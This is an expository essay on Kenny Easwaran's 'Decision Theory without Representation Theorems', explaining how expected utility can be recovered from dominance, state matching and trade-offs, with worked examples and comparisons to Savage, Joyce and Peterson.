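# Easwaran's "Decision Theory without Representation Theorems"

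## Why do without representation theorems?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. Its standard rule is to prefer the option with the higher expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers disagree about what justifies this rule. The orthodox approach starts with the agent's preferences and derives the probabilities and values from them. Kenny Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* instead takes the probabilities and values as given and works out what the agent ought to prefer. The paper appeared in *Philosophers' Imprint* 14, no. 27 (August 2014), when Easwaran was at Texas A&M University. He had been presenting versions of it since 2006.

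Some vocabulary first. A state is a way the world might be that settles what an act leads to. An outcome is everything the agent cares about in what an act leads to. An act (or gamble) is a function that gives an outcome for each state. If $P$ is the agent's probability function and $u$ her utility function, which puts a number on how good each outcome is, then the expected utility of an act $A$ is

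$$EU(A) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(A(s)).$$

Suppose a market trader has to rent either a covered stall or an open one, and gives rain a probability of 0.3. The covered stall is worth 6 to her whatever the weather. The open stall is worth 9 if it stays dry and 1 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6. To maximize expected utility, she should take the open stall, even though she will regret it if it rains.

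The dispute is about where numbers like 0.3 and 9 come from. On what Easwaran calls the naive view, these numbers describe the trader's state of mind independently of her preferences between stalls, and the rule then determines which stall she should prefer. He thinks this view was perhaps dominant from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth. On the orthodox view, which he attributes to Leonard Savage (1954) and Richard Jeffrey (1965), her preferences among acts are the basic facts, and the probabilities and utilities are mathematical constructs built from them.

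### What a representation theorem proves

The orthodox construction depends on a representation theorem. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) give the typical form in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, there is exactly one probability function and one utility function (up to the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature) whose expected utilities rank her options just as she does. One constraint is transitivity, which requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Others are more technical and vary between theorists.

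Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, explain how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries with known chances to derive numerical utilities from preferences. Suppose the trader can choose between the covered stall's takings for certain and a lottery over the open stall's best and worst results. If she is indifferent when the best result has a chance of 5/8, the covered stall's utility is five eighths of the way from worst to best, or 6 on a scale from 1 to 9. Savage derived probabilities from preferences too. For him, the trader's thinking dry weather more likely than rain means that she would rather stake a prize on dry weather than on rain.

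### Four complaints

Suppose the trader takes the covered stall. On the naive view, she has made a mistake. On the orthodox view, if her preferences obey the axioms, we were wrong to assign her the numbers 0.3 and 9, and the right numbers are whichever ones make the covered stall maximise expected utility. Easwaran objects that expected utility maximisation then stops being a norm and becomes a "conceptual necessity". Meacham and Weisberg likewise argue that if having degrees of belief and utilities just is having preferences that fit them, everyone subject to the rule already complies with it.

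An orthodox theorist can answer that the axioms on preferences supply the norm. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has broken a rule that preferences don't satisfy by definition. But the axioms give the trader very little guidance, since either stall maximises expected utility for some choice of probabilities and utilities. Alternatively, the theorist could construct the numbers from part of the trader's preferences and use them to correct the rest. Easwaran doubts that her preferences will always divide this way, and he sees no reason why one part should have authority over the other. If her small bets imply one probability of rain and her choice of stall implies another, the theorem doesn't help decide which to revise. This objection is to the view that the numbers are constructed from preferences, so it doesn't apply to a theorist who thinks the trader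 has real degrees of belief and uses the theorem only to measure them.

That theorist's problem is instead whether the measurement is accurate. Meacham and Weisberg remark that a cash machine can be represented as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe his mind. Ruling out such cases requires an extra premise, Representation Accuracy: when preferences have a unique expected utility representation, its probability and utility functions are the agent's actual degrees of belief and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise brings the triviality back if it is a definition and lacks support if it is an empirical claim. Experiments show real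 people regularly violating the axioms, and nobody has studied the psychology of agents who satisfy them.

Lyle Zynda raised a further difficulty in 2000, which is that the same preferences can be represented with degrees of belief that are not probabilities, provided one also changes the rule for combining them with utilities. Meacham and Weisberg, for example, replace each probability $p$ below 1 with $1/(1-p) - 2$. The trader's 0.3 for rain becomes about −0.57 and her 0.7 for dry weather about 1.33. These numbers break the laws of probability, but they keep the order of likelihood, and a rule that converts them back before weighting the utilities will rank the stalls exactly as before. We can't tell from her preferences which description is true of her. The word "unique" in the theorem means unique among probability functions combined by the expected utility rule.

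Zynda responded by treating all such representations as different notations for the same state of mind, and counting as real only what they share, such as her thinking dry weather likelier than rain. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much, because there is then no fact about whether she thinks dry weather *much* likelier, or whether she is more confident of it than her neighbour is. It is still an open question when two representations are notational variants, and Edward Elliott takes it up in the draft *Realism and representations in decision theory*.

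The best orthodox reply is probably in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*. It grants that the theorem doesn't force the expected utility reading, but argues by inference to the best explanation that if someone's preferences fit that pattern, the natural explanation is that she has those beliefs and desires. This is somewhat persuasive in the Zynda case, where the rival numbers look contrived. But a good explanation must also fit other evidence, such as what the agent says, fears and expects, and a theorist who uses that evidence has already conceded that belief is more than a construct out of preference.

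Easwaran's third complaint concerns very large values. If utility has no upper limit, a gamble can have infinite expected utility, as in the St. Petersburg game, whose prizes double as their probabilities halve. The continuity axiom, which von Neumann and Morgenstern used, implies that if you prefer this game to an apple and an apple to nothing, then you prefer the apple to some lottery offering a small chance of the game and otherwise nothing. But any such lottery also has infinite expected utility, so it should be preferred to the apple. The theorist has to drop the axiom or exclude the game, usually by setting an upper limit on utility. Easwaran, drawing on work by Vann McGee, objects that this rules out the puzzle cases by stipulation. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, who devised the related Pasadena game, had already argued that any particular limit would be ad hoc.

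How much a bound on utility matters depends on which decisions the theory is meant to cover. Axioms restricted to lotteries with finitely many prizes don't require utility to be bounded, but they also don't cover the St. Petersburg game. Perhaps value really is bounded, but that would be a substantive claim, and it would need a better argument than its usefulness in proving a theorem. Easwaran also objects that a theorist who wants to accommodate aversion to risk, as Lara Buchak does, has to devise new axioms and prove a new theorem from the start. He would prefer a theory whose parts can be replaced separately.

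The last complaint is that the traditional arguments for why degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability appeal to action. In a Dutch book argument, for example, someone has confidence 0.6 in a proposition X and 0.2 in its negation. If she will sell one-dollar bets at prices matching her confidence, a bookmaker can buy one on X for 60 cents and one on not-X for 20, and collect a dollar whatever happens. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, objects that this gives a prudential reason where the theory of knowledge needs an epistemic one, a reason to do with how well beliefs represent the world. Brian Skyrms had suggested that the sure loss dramatises a deeper inconsistency, which is that she values the same prospect differently under different descriptions. Joyce agrees, but points out that this inconsistency is still in her preferences. Easwaran makes the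 same objection to representation theorems. It has no force for a thoroughgoing pragmatist, who thinks beliefs have no merits apart from their effects on action, but only for those who think beliefs should be judged by how well they represent the world.

### The long run

The other familiar kind of justification is the long-run argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses alongside representation theorems. Long-run arguments start from probabilities and utilities, as Easwaran wants. By the law of large numbers, the average payoff of many independent repetitions of a gamble will very probably be close to its expected utility. Over a thousand market days with independent weather, the trader can expect to earn about 600 units more from the open stall than from the covered one, and the chance that she earns less is under one in a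 million.

Easwaran has two objections. First, a good sequence of choices can include bad ones, so showing that the sequence is good doesn't show that this Saturday's choice is. He compares rule utilitarianism, which justifies an act by the general policy it falls under and is criticised for giving odd verdicts in single cases. Second, a thousand days is not infinitely many, and it could rain on all of them. Maximising expected utility gives better odds, but always picking the safest option gives a better worst case, and we need a principle to explain why better odds should matter more.

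The obvious principle, to prefer whichever option is sufficiently likely to do better, conflicts with expected utility. A gamble with a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 will almost certainly beat doing nothing, yet its expected utility is about −9. Any principle that correctly weighs the size of the loss against its probability looks very much like the expected utility rule it is meant to justify.

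Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*. You start with £1 and may repeatedly bet everything you have on a fair coin. Heads triples your money and tails loses it all. If your utility is linear in pounds, each bet has positive expected value, so you always accept. After ten tosses your expected wealth is nearly £58, but the chance that you have nothing is 1,023 in 1,024. So it is false, without further conditions, that if you maximise expected utility you will probably end up well off. The example is consistent with the law of large numbers, since the stakes depend on earlier results.

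### Probabilities from accuracy

Easwaran therefore needs a source of probabilities that doesn't presuppose a theory of preference, and he takes one from Joyce. Joyce treats a degree of belief as an estimate of a truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false, and the closer the estimate, the better. A measure of inaccuracy assigns a penalty to each set of degrees of belief in each possible world. Joyce argues for constraints on such measures and proves that, on any measure that meets them, if a set of degrees of belief breaks the laws of probability, some alternative that obeys them is more accurate *in every possible world*.

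For example, the person with credence 0.6 in X and 0.2 in not-X has a Brier score, the average squared distance of her credences from the truth values, of 0.10 if X is true and 0.50 if X is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would have been closer to the truth in both cases, with scores of 0.09 and 0.49.

This verdict rests on dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it does better in every state. Joyce was careful to use a principle that doesn't involve probabilities. Roger Rosenkrantz had earlier assumed that a rational agent minimises her *expected* inaccuracy, and Joyce objected that expectations only make sense for someone whose beliefs already obey the laws of probability. For anyone else, the expectation can change with how she divides up the possibilities.

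Easwaran proposes starting with dominance as the basic rule of rational preference. Joyce applies dominance to accuracy to show that degrees of belief must be probabilities. Those probabilities, together with dominance and some rules about when to be indifferent, yield expected utility. The arguments of Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, and of others who use *expected* accuracy to say how beliefs should respond to evidence, must come after this step because they rely on it. It would be circular to base a theory of preference on probabilities that came from a full theory of preference, but Joyce borrows only dominance, which Easwaran assumes anyway.

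Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object to Easwaran's remark that Joyce assumes nothing about rational preference "beyond dominance", and ask where the numbers for accuracy come from. Suppose Alison is right about William Taft's moustache and wrong about chemistry, while Bill is right about chemistry and wrong about the moustache. Whose beliefs are more accurate overall depends on how much each subject counts, and they argue that nothing purely epistemic settles that. A decision theorist could use the agent's preferences to weight the subjects, but then the probabilities would depend on preferences after all.

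The worry is real, and it affects even the small example. Let X count for nine tenths of the score and not-X for one tenth. The penalties for (0.6, 0.2) become 0.148 if X is true and 0.388 if X is false, and those for (0.7, 0.3) become 0.09 and 0.49, so the supposed improvement is now worse if X is false. Another pair, (0.62, 0.38), does better in both cases. The person's beliefs can therefore be improved under either weighting, but which beliefs would improve on them depends on the weights. Joyce could accept this. He allows that accuracy may be too vague for a single measure and looks for what holds on every reasonable way of making it precise, and *some* better alternative does exist on all of them. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that a precise version of accuracy needn't be numerical. The argument therefore avoids circularity only if one can defend numerical accuracy without appealing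 to preference, and Joyce's paper mostly takes the numbers for granted.

Easwaran's formal results don't depend on where the probabilities come from. As a fallback, he says that an orthodox theorist could obtain the probabilities from a representation theorem and then adopt the rest of his theory. That theorist would give up the foundation he recommends, on which belief and value are features of an agent's psychology that don't depend on her preferences among acts.

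### Peterson's earlier attempts

Martin Peterson had already tried to argue in this direction. In *An argument for the principle of maximizing expected utility* (2002), he breaks the principle into a sequence of simpler rules, each meant to be reasonable on its own, that transform one description of a decision problem into another. He uses neither the law of large numbers nor the independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer one prize to another, you also prefer any lottery offering the first to an otherwise identical lottery offering the second. He followed this with an axiomatic version in 2004. The forum post *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* describes it as an "ex ante" approach, in which the agent assigns probabilities and utilities to outcomes and derives her preferences over acts from four axioms.

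Easwaran considers Peterson's project similar to his own but narrower in aim. Peterson wanted to identify the best of the options an agent actually has. Easwaran wants to order a very large set of acts, most of which nobody will ever be able to perform, including the inferior ones, because some ways of being irrational are worse than others. The ordering may have gaps. If two careers are too different to compare, for instance, the agent may be required neither to prefer one nor to be indifferent between them. Easwaran builds the ordering in stages, starting from dominance, and checks at each stage that the additions don't reverse any preference already established.

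## Dominance and the matching of equally probable states

If you ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then you ought to prefer A to C. Easwaran builds his theory on this observation. He starts with a few strict preferences that hardly anyone would dispute, looks for pairs of acts between which you ought to be indifferent, and combines these preferences and indifferences to derive new preferences.

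For example, you should presumably prefer a gamble that pays £12 if a coin lands heads and £2 if it lands tails to one that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails. Suppose you should also be indifferent between the second gamble and one that pays £10 if a die lands odd and nothing if it lands even. Then you should prefer the first gamble to the one on the die.

### Keeping the additions consistent

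A new indifference is a problem if it holds between two acts that the theory already ranks. Easwaran calls a strict preference and an indifference compatible if they never conflict, so that you are never required both to prefer A to B and to be indifferent between them. He has to check all the indifferences together, because rules that are each compatible with a preference can conflict with it when combined. If you should prefer A to B, one rule might make you indifferent between B and C, and another between C and A, which together would make you indifferent between A and B.

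Comparing two acts would be laborious if it required long chains in which you prefer A to B, are indifferent between B and C, prefer C to D, and so on. Easwaran avoids this by using relations that *commute*, meaning that you can take a preference step and an indifference step in either order and reach the same act. In the example, you could first note that you are indifferent between £12-or-£2 on the coin and £12-or-£2 on the die, and then that £12-or-£2 on the die is better than £10-or-nothing on the die. You can therefore move all the preferences in a chain to the front and all the indifferences to the back. Transitivity then reduces the chain to one preference and one indifference.

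The second route uses a gamble that doesn't appear in the first, £12-or-£2 on the die. This is why Easwaran needs such a large set of acts. You needn't have been offered that gamble or have thought about it. There only has to be a fact about how you ought to rank it, whereas Savage and Jeffrey had to imagine an agent who actually has preferences over all the acts in their theories.

You can't treat the gaps that each stage leaves in the ordering as indifferences. Suppose you can't compare a career in the army with one in the priesthood. The army with an extra £100 is better than the army without it. If a missing preference counted as indifference, you would have to prefer the army plus £100 to the priesthood, so £100 would settle your choice of career. Later stages close some gaps, but others may be permanent. You can still rely on the verdicts of an unfinished version of the theory, because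 every new rule must be compatible with the old ones. Attractive principles can still conflict with each other, and when they do, Easwaran has to give one up.

### Strict dominance

The only strict preference he starts with is strict dominance. For acts with the same states,

$$A \succ B \quad\text{if } A(s) \text{ is better than } B(s) \text{ in every state } s.$$

Dominance requires a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities or numerical utilities. If you prefer apples to oranges and oranges to nothing, and someone is about to draw a ball from an urn, you should prefer "an apple if it's black, an orange if not" to "an orange if it's black, nothing if not".

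Strict dominance settles very little else. It doesn't rank 20 dollars for certain against a gamble that pays 10 dollars if a Democrat wins the presidency and 30 if not. It doesn't rank the market trader's two stalls, because the open one is better in dry weather and worse in rain. It doesn't even rank £10 on heads and £5 on tails above £10 on heads and nothing on tails, because the two tie on heads. Weak dominance, which requires only that an act be at least as good in every state and better in at least one, would settle that last case. Easwaran leaves it out of the foundations because it conflicts with an indifference he would rather keep.

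### Matching one act's states with another's

Easwaran allows acts to have different sets of states, whereas Savage gave all acts the same set. For example, tossing a coin has a state in which the coin lands heads and another in which it lands tails. To give the same states to the act of leaving the coin in your pocket, you would have to suppose that there is a fact about how it would have landed had you tossed it, and Easwaran considers that a strong metaphysical commitment. But strict dominance can't compare acts that have different states.

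Permutation equivalence fills this gap. It applies when the states of A can be matched one to one with the states of B by a function $g$ that takes every set of states to a set of equal probability. If some such $g$ also makes the outcomes agree, so that $A(s) = B(g(s))$ for every $s$, you should be indifferent between A and B. For example, if heads is matched to odd and tails to even, £10 on heads is equivalent to £10 on an odd number.

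The rule also yields new preferences between acts that share their states. For example, one act might give 3 units of value on heads and 1 on tails, while another gives 0 on heads and 2 on tails. Neither dominates the other, but the second is equivalent to an act that gives 2 on heads and 0 on tails. The first strictly dominates that act, so an agent should prefer the first to the second.

This reasoning becomes controversial when some outcomes are incomparable. Suppose a fair coin will decide your career. Option Left gives you the army on heads and the priesthood on tails, plus £100 either way. Option Right gives you the priesthood on heads and the army on tails, with no £100. If you swap the two states in Right, Left strictly dominates the result, so by Easwaran's rules you should prefer Left. Yet however the coin lands, Left's outcome isn't better than Right's, because the careers are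 incomparable and £100 doesn't change that.

Caspar Hare cautiously defends a view with the same consequence, prospectism, on which you should judge options by the probabilities they give to outcomes. Critics object that it can require an option that couldn't turn out better than its rival. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* argues that the arguments for this objection are too quick, but that prospectism has worse problems. The objection doesn't seem decisive in the career case, since Left gives you the same chance of each career as Right does, plus £100. Still, anyone who thinks you needn't prefer Left has to reject permutation equivalence or restrict it to comparable outcomes.

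### Who decides which states match?

An urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. You can bet on either colour, for a prize of one dollar or two. Easwaran ranks a two-dollar bet above a one-dollar bet on the same colour. This ranking requires weak dominance, because both bets pay nothing if the other colour comes up. Weak dominance is safe here because there are only two states.

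How a bet on black compares with a bet on white depends on whether you treat the colours as interchangeable. If you do, one dollar on black is equivalent to one dollar on white, and two dollars on either colour is better than one on the other, so all four bets are ranked. If you think you know too little about the urn to equate the colours, bets on different colours stay unranked.

Easwaran mentions a third response, which is to prefer two dollars on either colour to one dollar on the other but have no view about how equal bets compare. This is quite reasonable if, for example, you are only willing to say that the chance of black is between 0.4 and 0.6. Two dollars on black is then worth between $0.80 and $1.20, and one dollar on white between $0.40 and $0.60, so the first bet is better throughout that range. Which of two equal bets is better depends on the exact chance. No version of Easwaran's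 theory can produce this response, because his method reaches new preferences only through indifferences, and here there are none to use.

Newcomb's problem raises the same question about matching. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars. An opaque box holds a million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. In *Ambiguity and logic*, Schick (2003) argues that to explain a choice we need to know how the agent understands the problem, as well as what she believes and wants. Easwaran takes from the book the idea that taking one box and taking both have separate sets of states, so we have to decide which states in one set correspond to which in the other.

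| Matching | State | One box (dollars) | Both boxes (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contents | Opaque box full | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| By contents | Opaque box empty | 0 | 1,000 |
| By prediction | Predictor right | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| By prediction | Predictor wrong | 0 | 1,001,000 |

Causal decision theorists, who judge acts by their effects, match the states by the contents of the box, so taking both boxes dominates. Schick matches them by whether the predictor was right, so neither act dominates. Easwaran's theory can accommodate either matching, and he doesn't try to choose between them.

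Because a matching must preserve probability, the dispute about matching depends on the older dispute about which probabilities should guide choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. If we use probabilities conditional on your choice, the box is full with probability 0.99 given that you take one box and 0.01 given that you take both. Matching by contents then pairs states of unequal probability, while Schick's matching pairs states that each have probability 0.99. A causal theorist gives a full box the same probability whatever you do, since your choice can't affect the contents. Matching by contents then preserves probability, and Schick's matching generally doesn't.

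Not all two-boxers rely on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend taking both boxes but offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle behind the standard argument for doing so.

### When matching contradicts dominance

Suppose a lottery draws an integer, positive or negative, with every integer equally probable. Act A pays $s$ if the number drawn is $s$, and act B pays $s + 1$. B strictly dominates A, since it pays one more whatever number is drawn. But B is also A with each payoff shifted to the integer one lower. For example, A pays 5 on the number 5 and B pays 5 on the number 4, and these numbers are equally probable. If shifting a set of integers by one never changes its probability, permutation equivalence requires indifference between A and B.

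This can't happen with finitely many states. If you keep moving from each state to its match, you eventually return to the first, so the payoff can't have risen at every step. With infinitely many states, Easwaran needs extra conditions, and he proves that either of two sets of conditions is enough.

Theorems 6 and 8 both use the idea of a null set. A set is null if, for every number $n$, some state space contains $n$ non-overlapping sets that are each at least as probable as it. With numerical probabilities, a null set has probability zero. Theorem 6 assumes that probability is *regular*, meaning that only the empty set is null. Matching is then compatible with weak dominance, and so with strict dominance. Theorem 8 shows only that matching is compatible with strict dominance, but it makes weaker assumptions about probability. It assumes that the union of countably many null sets is always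 null, which follows if probabilities are countably additive (the probability of the union of countably many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their probabilities). It also requires the outcomes to be separable, which roughly means that their values can be placed on the real number line.

The proof of Theorem 8 starts from a supposed counterexample, an act that pays less in every state's match than in the state itself. Every drop in payoff is bigger than 1/n for some n, so for some $\varepsilon > 0$ the states with drops bigger than $\varepsilon$ form a non-null set. This set can be divided by payoff into countably many bands, each $\varepsilon$ wide. The match of a state in one of these bands falls below the band, and repeated matching only takes it lower. Each band therefore has infinitely many equally probable copies that don't overlap, which makes it null. This is a contradiction, because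 countably many null bands can't make up a non-null set.

The integer lottery fails both conditions. Each integer has probability zero, because equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1 over enough integers, yet together the integers have probability 1. Countable additivity would rule the lottery out, but Bruno de Finetti and Savage both resisted making it a requirement of rationality. The laws that Easwaran takes from Joyce's accuracy argument only require probabilities to add up over finitely many sets, so he needs a separate argument for countable additivity.

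Savage's theory has a similar problem, however. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a forum post reporting joint work with Jingni Yang, proves that with countably many states his axioms always make you indifferent between some act and an improvement on it, even though the improvement covers a set of states with positive probability. In the integer lottery, for example, an act can be improved by listing the integers in some order and adding 1/n to the payoff on the nth. Any finite set of integers has probability zero, and the gain on the rest can be made as small as you like by excluding enough integers, so expected utility doesn't rise. *Savage Without Monotonicity* also uses gains that shrink towards zero. Peter Wakker and Maxwell Stinchcombe had found related failures in the 1990s. The usual repair is to require countable additivity and to stop counting every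 function from states to outcomes as an act. Easwaran does both, so these assumptions aren't a special disadvantage of his approach.

### Giving up weak dominance

Even with countable additivity, matching can conflict with weak dominance. Suppose a point is picked at random on a circle, with probability spread evenly, so that rotating the circle preserves probability. Act A pays $n$ at the point $n$ radians counterclockwise from a fixed starting point, for every nonzero integer $n$, and 0 everywhere else. No two of these points coincide, because a full turn is $2\pi$ radians and $\pi$ is irrational.

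Suppose B pays at each point what A pays one radian further on. B then pays $n + 1$ where A pays $n$, and the same as A at all other points, so B weakly dominates A. (Easwaran's inequality seems to be reversed here, but the conflict is the same.) Yet B is a rotation of A, so permutation equivalence requires indifference between them. Strict dominance doesn't conflict with this, since the two acts pay the same almost everywhere. Bounding utility wouldn't remove the conflict, because payoffs that rise with $n$ without ever exceeding 1 also produce it.

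Easwaran finds it more plausible to keep the indifference between A and B, but says such cases need more research. The two acts give the same chances of the same outcomes, and B improves on A only at points with a total probability of zero. But B can't do worse than A and might do better, so you seem to lose nothing by preferring it. The economist Manski counts any decision rule that respects weak and stochastic dominance as rational, and Easwaran's theory wouldn't qualify.

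Regular probabilities, which give each point on the circle some tiny positive probability, save weak dominance, but rotating a set of points can then change its probability, so the circle loses its symmetry. For example, take the points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on radians. Rotating them by one radian gives the same set without its first point. Since that point has positive probability, the rotated set is less probable than the original.

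Easwaran's choice is reasonable for the circle, but strict dominance is a very weak replacement. It doesn't rank a bet that pays £10 or £5 above a bet on the same coin that pays £10 or nothing. Matching doesn't help, because however you rearrange the second bet's payoffs, it pays £10 in some state, and the first never pays more than that. Trade-off equivalence, the next indifference he adds, solves this problem when differences in value can be measured, but not when outcomes can only be ranked, as with apples and oranges.

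A principle between the two would avoid this. On this principle, you should prefer A to B if A is at least as good in every state and better on a set of states with positive probability. It follows that you should prefer £10-or-£5, but nothing follows about the circle. Given countable additivity and real-valued outcomes, the principle is also compatible with matching. If we rescale the payoffs to be bounded while keeping their order, equivalent acts have the same average payoff, but an act that is better on a set of positive probability and nowhere worse has a higher one. Easwaran considers only strict and weak dominance, and this principle seems a better starting point than either.

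### Stochastic dominance

One act stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. The act that pays 3 on heads and 1 on tails stochastically dominates the one that pays 0 on heads and 2 on tails, and matching the states showed why you should prefer it.

Easwaran generalises this by assuming that probability is homogeneous. This means that whenever one set is no more probable than another, a probability-preserving matching pairs the first with some or all of the second. A space with three states of probability 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 isn't homogeneous, because the first state is as probable as the other two together but you can't match one state with two. Infinite sequences of coin tosses are homogeneous, given a suitable definition of "equally probable".

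Easwaran then proves that two discrete acts, whose possible outcomes each have positive probability, are permutation equivalent if each outcome has the same probability under both. He lists the outcomes and matches the states for one outcome at a time, without disturbing the matches already made. He conjectures that the same holds for acts in general. For discrete acts, it follows that strict dominance and matching together give the verdicts of stochastic dominance, but only as he defines it. His definition requires the better act to be strictly more likely to do well at *every* level. The ordinary definition also favours an act that yields £10 or £5 over one that yields £10 or nothing, and to get that verdict he would need something like the intermediate principle.

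Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, considers the case for stochastic dominance much stronger than the case for maximising expected utility, since it requires only that you prefer a given chance of a better payoff to the same chance of a worse one. But on its own it seems to put no limits on how cautious or reckless you may be. Tarsney argues that it becomes much more demanding if you are also very uncertain about how much value the world contains apart from your choice. Without such background uncertainty, it doesn't settle whether you should take 1 unit for certain or toss a coin for 3 units or nothing, because the sure thing is more likely to give you at least 1 and the coin is more likely to give you 3.

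## Trade-offs and the recovery of expected utility

Dominance and matching don't settle whether you should take 1 unit of value for certain or toss a fair coin for 3 units or nothing. Expected utility theory favours the coin, which is worth 1.5 units on average. To judge whether the 2 extra units on heads make up for the 1 you lose on tails, you need to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just how they are ordered.

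### Moving value between states

Easwaran therefore assumes that there are differences between outcomes, and that they behave much like differences between numbers. For example, the difference between nothing and an orange plus the difference between an orange and an apple equals the difference between nothing and an apple. But the differences needn't be real numbers. If you would rather have one more friend than any sum of money, the difference a friend makes is greater than any multiple of the difference a pound makes. Some differences may not exist, such as the one between a career in the army and a career in the priesthood.

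Easwaran assumes that adding any difference to any outcome gives another outcome, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. If an apple is better than an orange, there must be something better than the apple by the same amount, something better than that by the same amount, and so on. With real-valued utilities, this means that value has no upper or lower limit. Easwaran criticized orthodox theorists for stipulating a limit on utility, but his own assumption rules one out by stipulation. He needs it to show that trade-offs commute with dominance.

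Two acts A and B with the same states differ by a trade-off if there are a difference $d$ and two non-overlapping, equally probable sets of states, $S_1$ and $S_2$, such that

$$A(s) - B(s) = d \ \text{ on } S_1, \qquad B(s) - A(s) = d \ \text{ on } S_2,$$

and the acts are equally good in all other states. Easwaran's rule is that you should be indifferent between A and B. Two acts are trade-off equivalent if a finite chain of such steps connects them.

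In the coin case, you can move 1.5 units from heads to tails. You then get 1.5 either way, which strictly dominates a sure 1, so you should toss the coin. The rule also ranks a pair of bets that strict dominance and matching could not. If value is proportional to money, a coin bet that pays £10 or £5 is equivalent to a sure £7.50, and one that pays £10 or nothing is equivalent to a sure £5.

Now suppose you draw a card and get 8 units if it's a spade and nothing if it's a heart, a diamond or a club. Write this act as (8, 0, 0, 0). You can move 2 units at a time from spades to each of the other suits:

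$$(8,0,0,0) \to (6,2,0,0) \to (4,2,2,0) \to (2,2,2,2).$$

The last act strictly dominates a sure 1, so you should prefer the original gamble to a sure 1. No single trade-off leads from the first act to the last, because spades lose 6 while the other suits gain 2 each, so Easwaran has to allow chains of trade-offs.

Trade-offs extend the idea behind matching. Swapping the outcomes of two equally probable states moves the whole difference between those outcomes from one state to the other, while a trade-off can move just part of it. You can also trade one state against two that are each half as probable, which matching doesn't allow.

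### From four suits to expected utility

Theorem 14 generalises the card example. It assumes that probabilities, utilities and differences are real numbers, and that probability is divisible. This means that every set of states with positive probability has a subset with a smaller positive probability. If acts A and B are defined on the same states and have bounded utilities, and A has a higher expected utility than B, then dominance and trade-offs together require you to prefer A to B.

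The main step of the proof is to level out an act's value across states. If an act has finitely many outcomes, and its utilities and probabilities are all rational, you can divide the states into equally probable cells and move value between them in equal units until every cell contains the average. For the market trader's open stall, there are ten cells of probability 0.1, seven dry ones worth 9 and three wet ones worth 1. Moving 0.8 units from a dry cell to a wet one 21 times leaves 6.6 in every cell, which strictly dominates the covered stall's 6.

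Other bounded acts need an approximation first. For example, a spinner that stops at random between 0 and 1 and pays the number it stops at has an expected utility of 0.5. To show that it beats a sure 0.4, you can divide the range into ten equal bands and consider an act that pays, throughout each band, 0.01 less than the lowest number in it. The spinner strictly dominates this act, which levels out to 0.44, more than the sure 0.4. In general, if A has higher expected utility than B, you approximate A from below and B from above, closely enough that the approximation to A still has the higher expected utility. You then level out both approximations and compare the two constants. Because trade-offs commute with dominance, you should prefer A to B.

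Divisibility matters even for the trader. If her only states are "rain" and "dry", no two sets of states have the same positive probability, so she can't make any trade-offs and the theory doesn't rank the stalls, whereas expected utility theory does. Easwaran acknowledges that divisibility is the one condition that the standard theory doesn't require. The trader could distinguish finer states, for example by combining the weather with the last digit of a random number. But she would then also need to be indifferent between an act and the same act described more finely. Easwaran's matchings don't establish this indifference, because they pair states one to one, so it would have to be added as a separate rule, though an easy one to accept.

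Easwaran also proves, in Theorem 12, that trade-offs never lead from an act to one that it strictly dominates. The proof assumes that outcomes and probabilities are linearly ordered and that probability is additive and homogeneous, but it doesn't require numerical probabilities. It rearranges a chain of trade-offs so that no state gains at one step and loses at another. For example, moving 3 units from the first state to the second and then 2 from the second to the third turns (3, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 2), but the second state gains and then loses. Moving 2 units from the first state to the third and 1 from the first to the second gives the same result without this reversal. If the original act strictly dominated the final one, the outcome would be worse in every state after the rearranged trade-offs. This is impossible, because whenever outcomes get worse in a set of states with positive probability,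 they improve in an equally probable set.

Easwaran proves that this rearrangement is possible for chains of two steps, but says only that the construction "should generalize" to longer ones. When values and probabilities are numbers, a shorter argument covers chains of any length. The total change a chain makes takes finitely many values and averages zero, so it can't lower the value in every state, because then its average would be negative.

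Theorem 13 shows that trade-offs and matching together are compatible with dominance. Easwaran assumes real-valued outcomes and countably additive probability. For each level of value $x$, he takes the probability that A pays at most $x$, subtracts it from the same probability for B, and adds up the results over all levels:

$$\int \big(P(B \le x) - P(A \le x)\big)\,dx.$$

For bounded acts, the total is the expected utility of A minus that of B. It is zero if A and B are trade-off equivalent, and positive if dominance and matching favour A, so the two verdicts can't conflict. You can therefore compare a gamble on a card with one on a roulette wheel, as long as some matching connects their states. However, trade-offs still conflict with weak dominance, as matching does.

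### A sure 3 against the number of tosses

Easwaran says in his abstract that the theory can make "all the decisions of classical expected utility theory". In the overview in section 3, he says more specifically that trade-offs and dominance give all preferences between acts of finite expected value on the same states. Theorem 14 covers only acts with bounded utilities, which is an important difference because an act with unbounded utilities can still have finite expected value.

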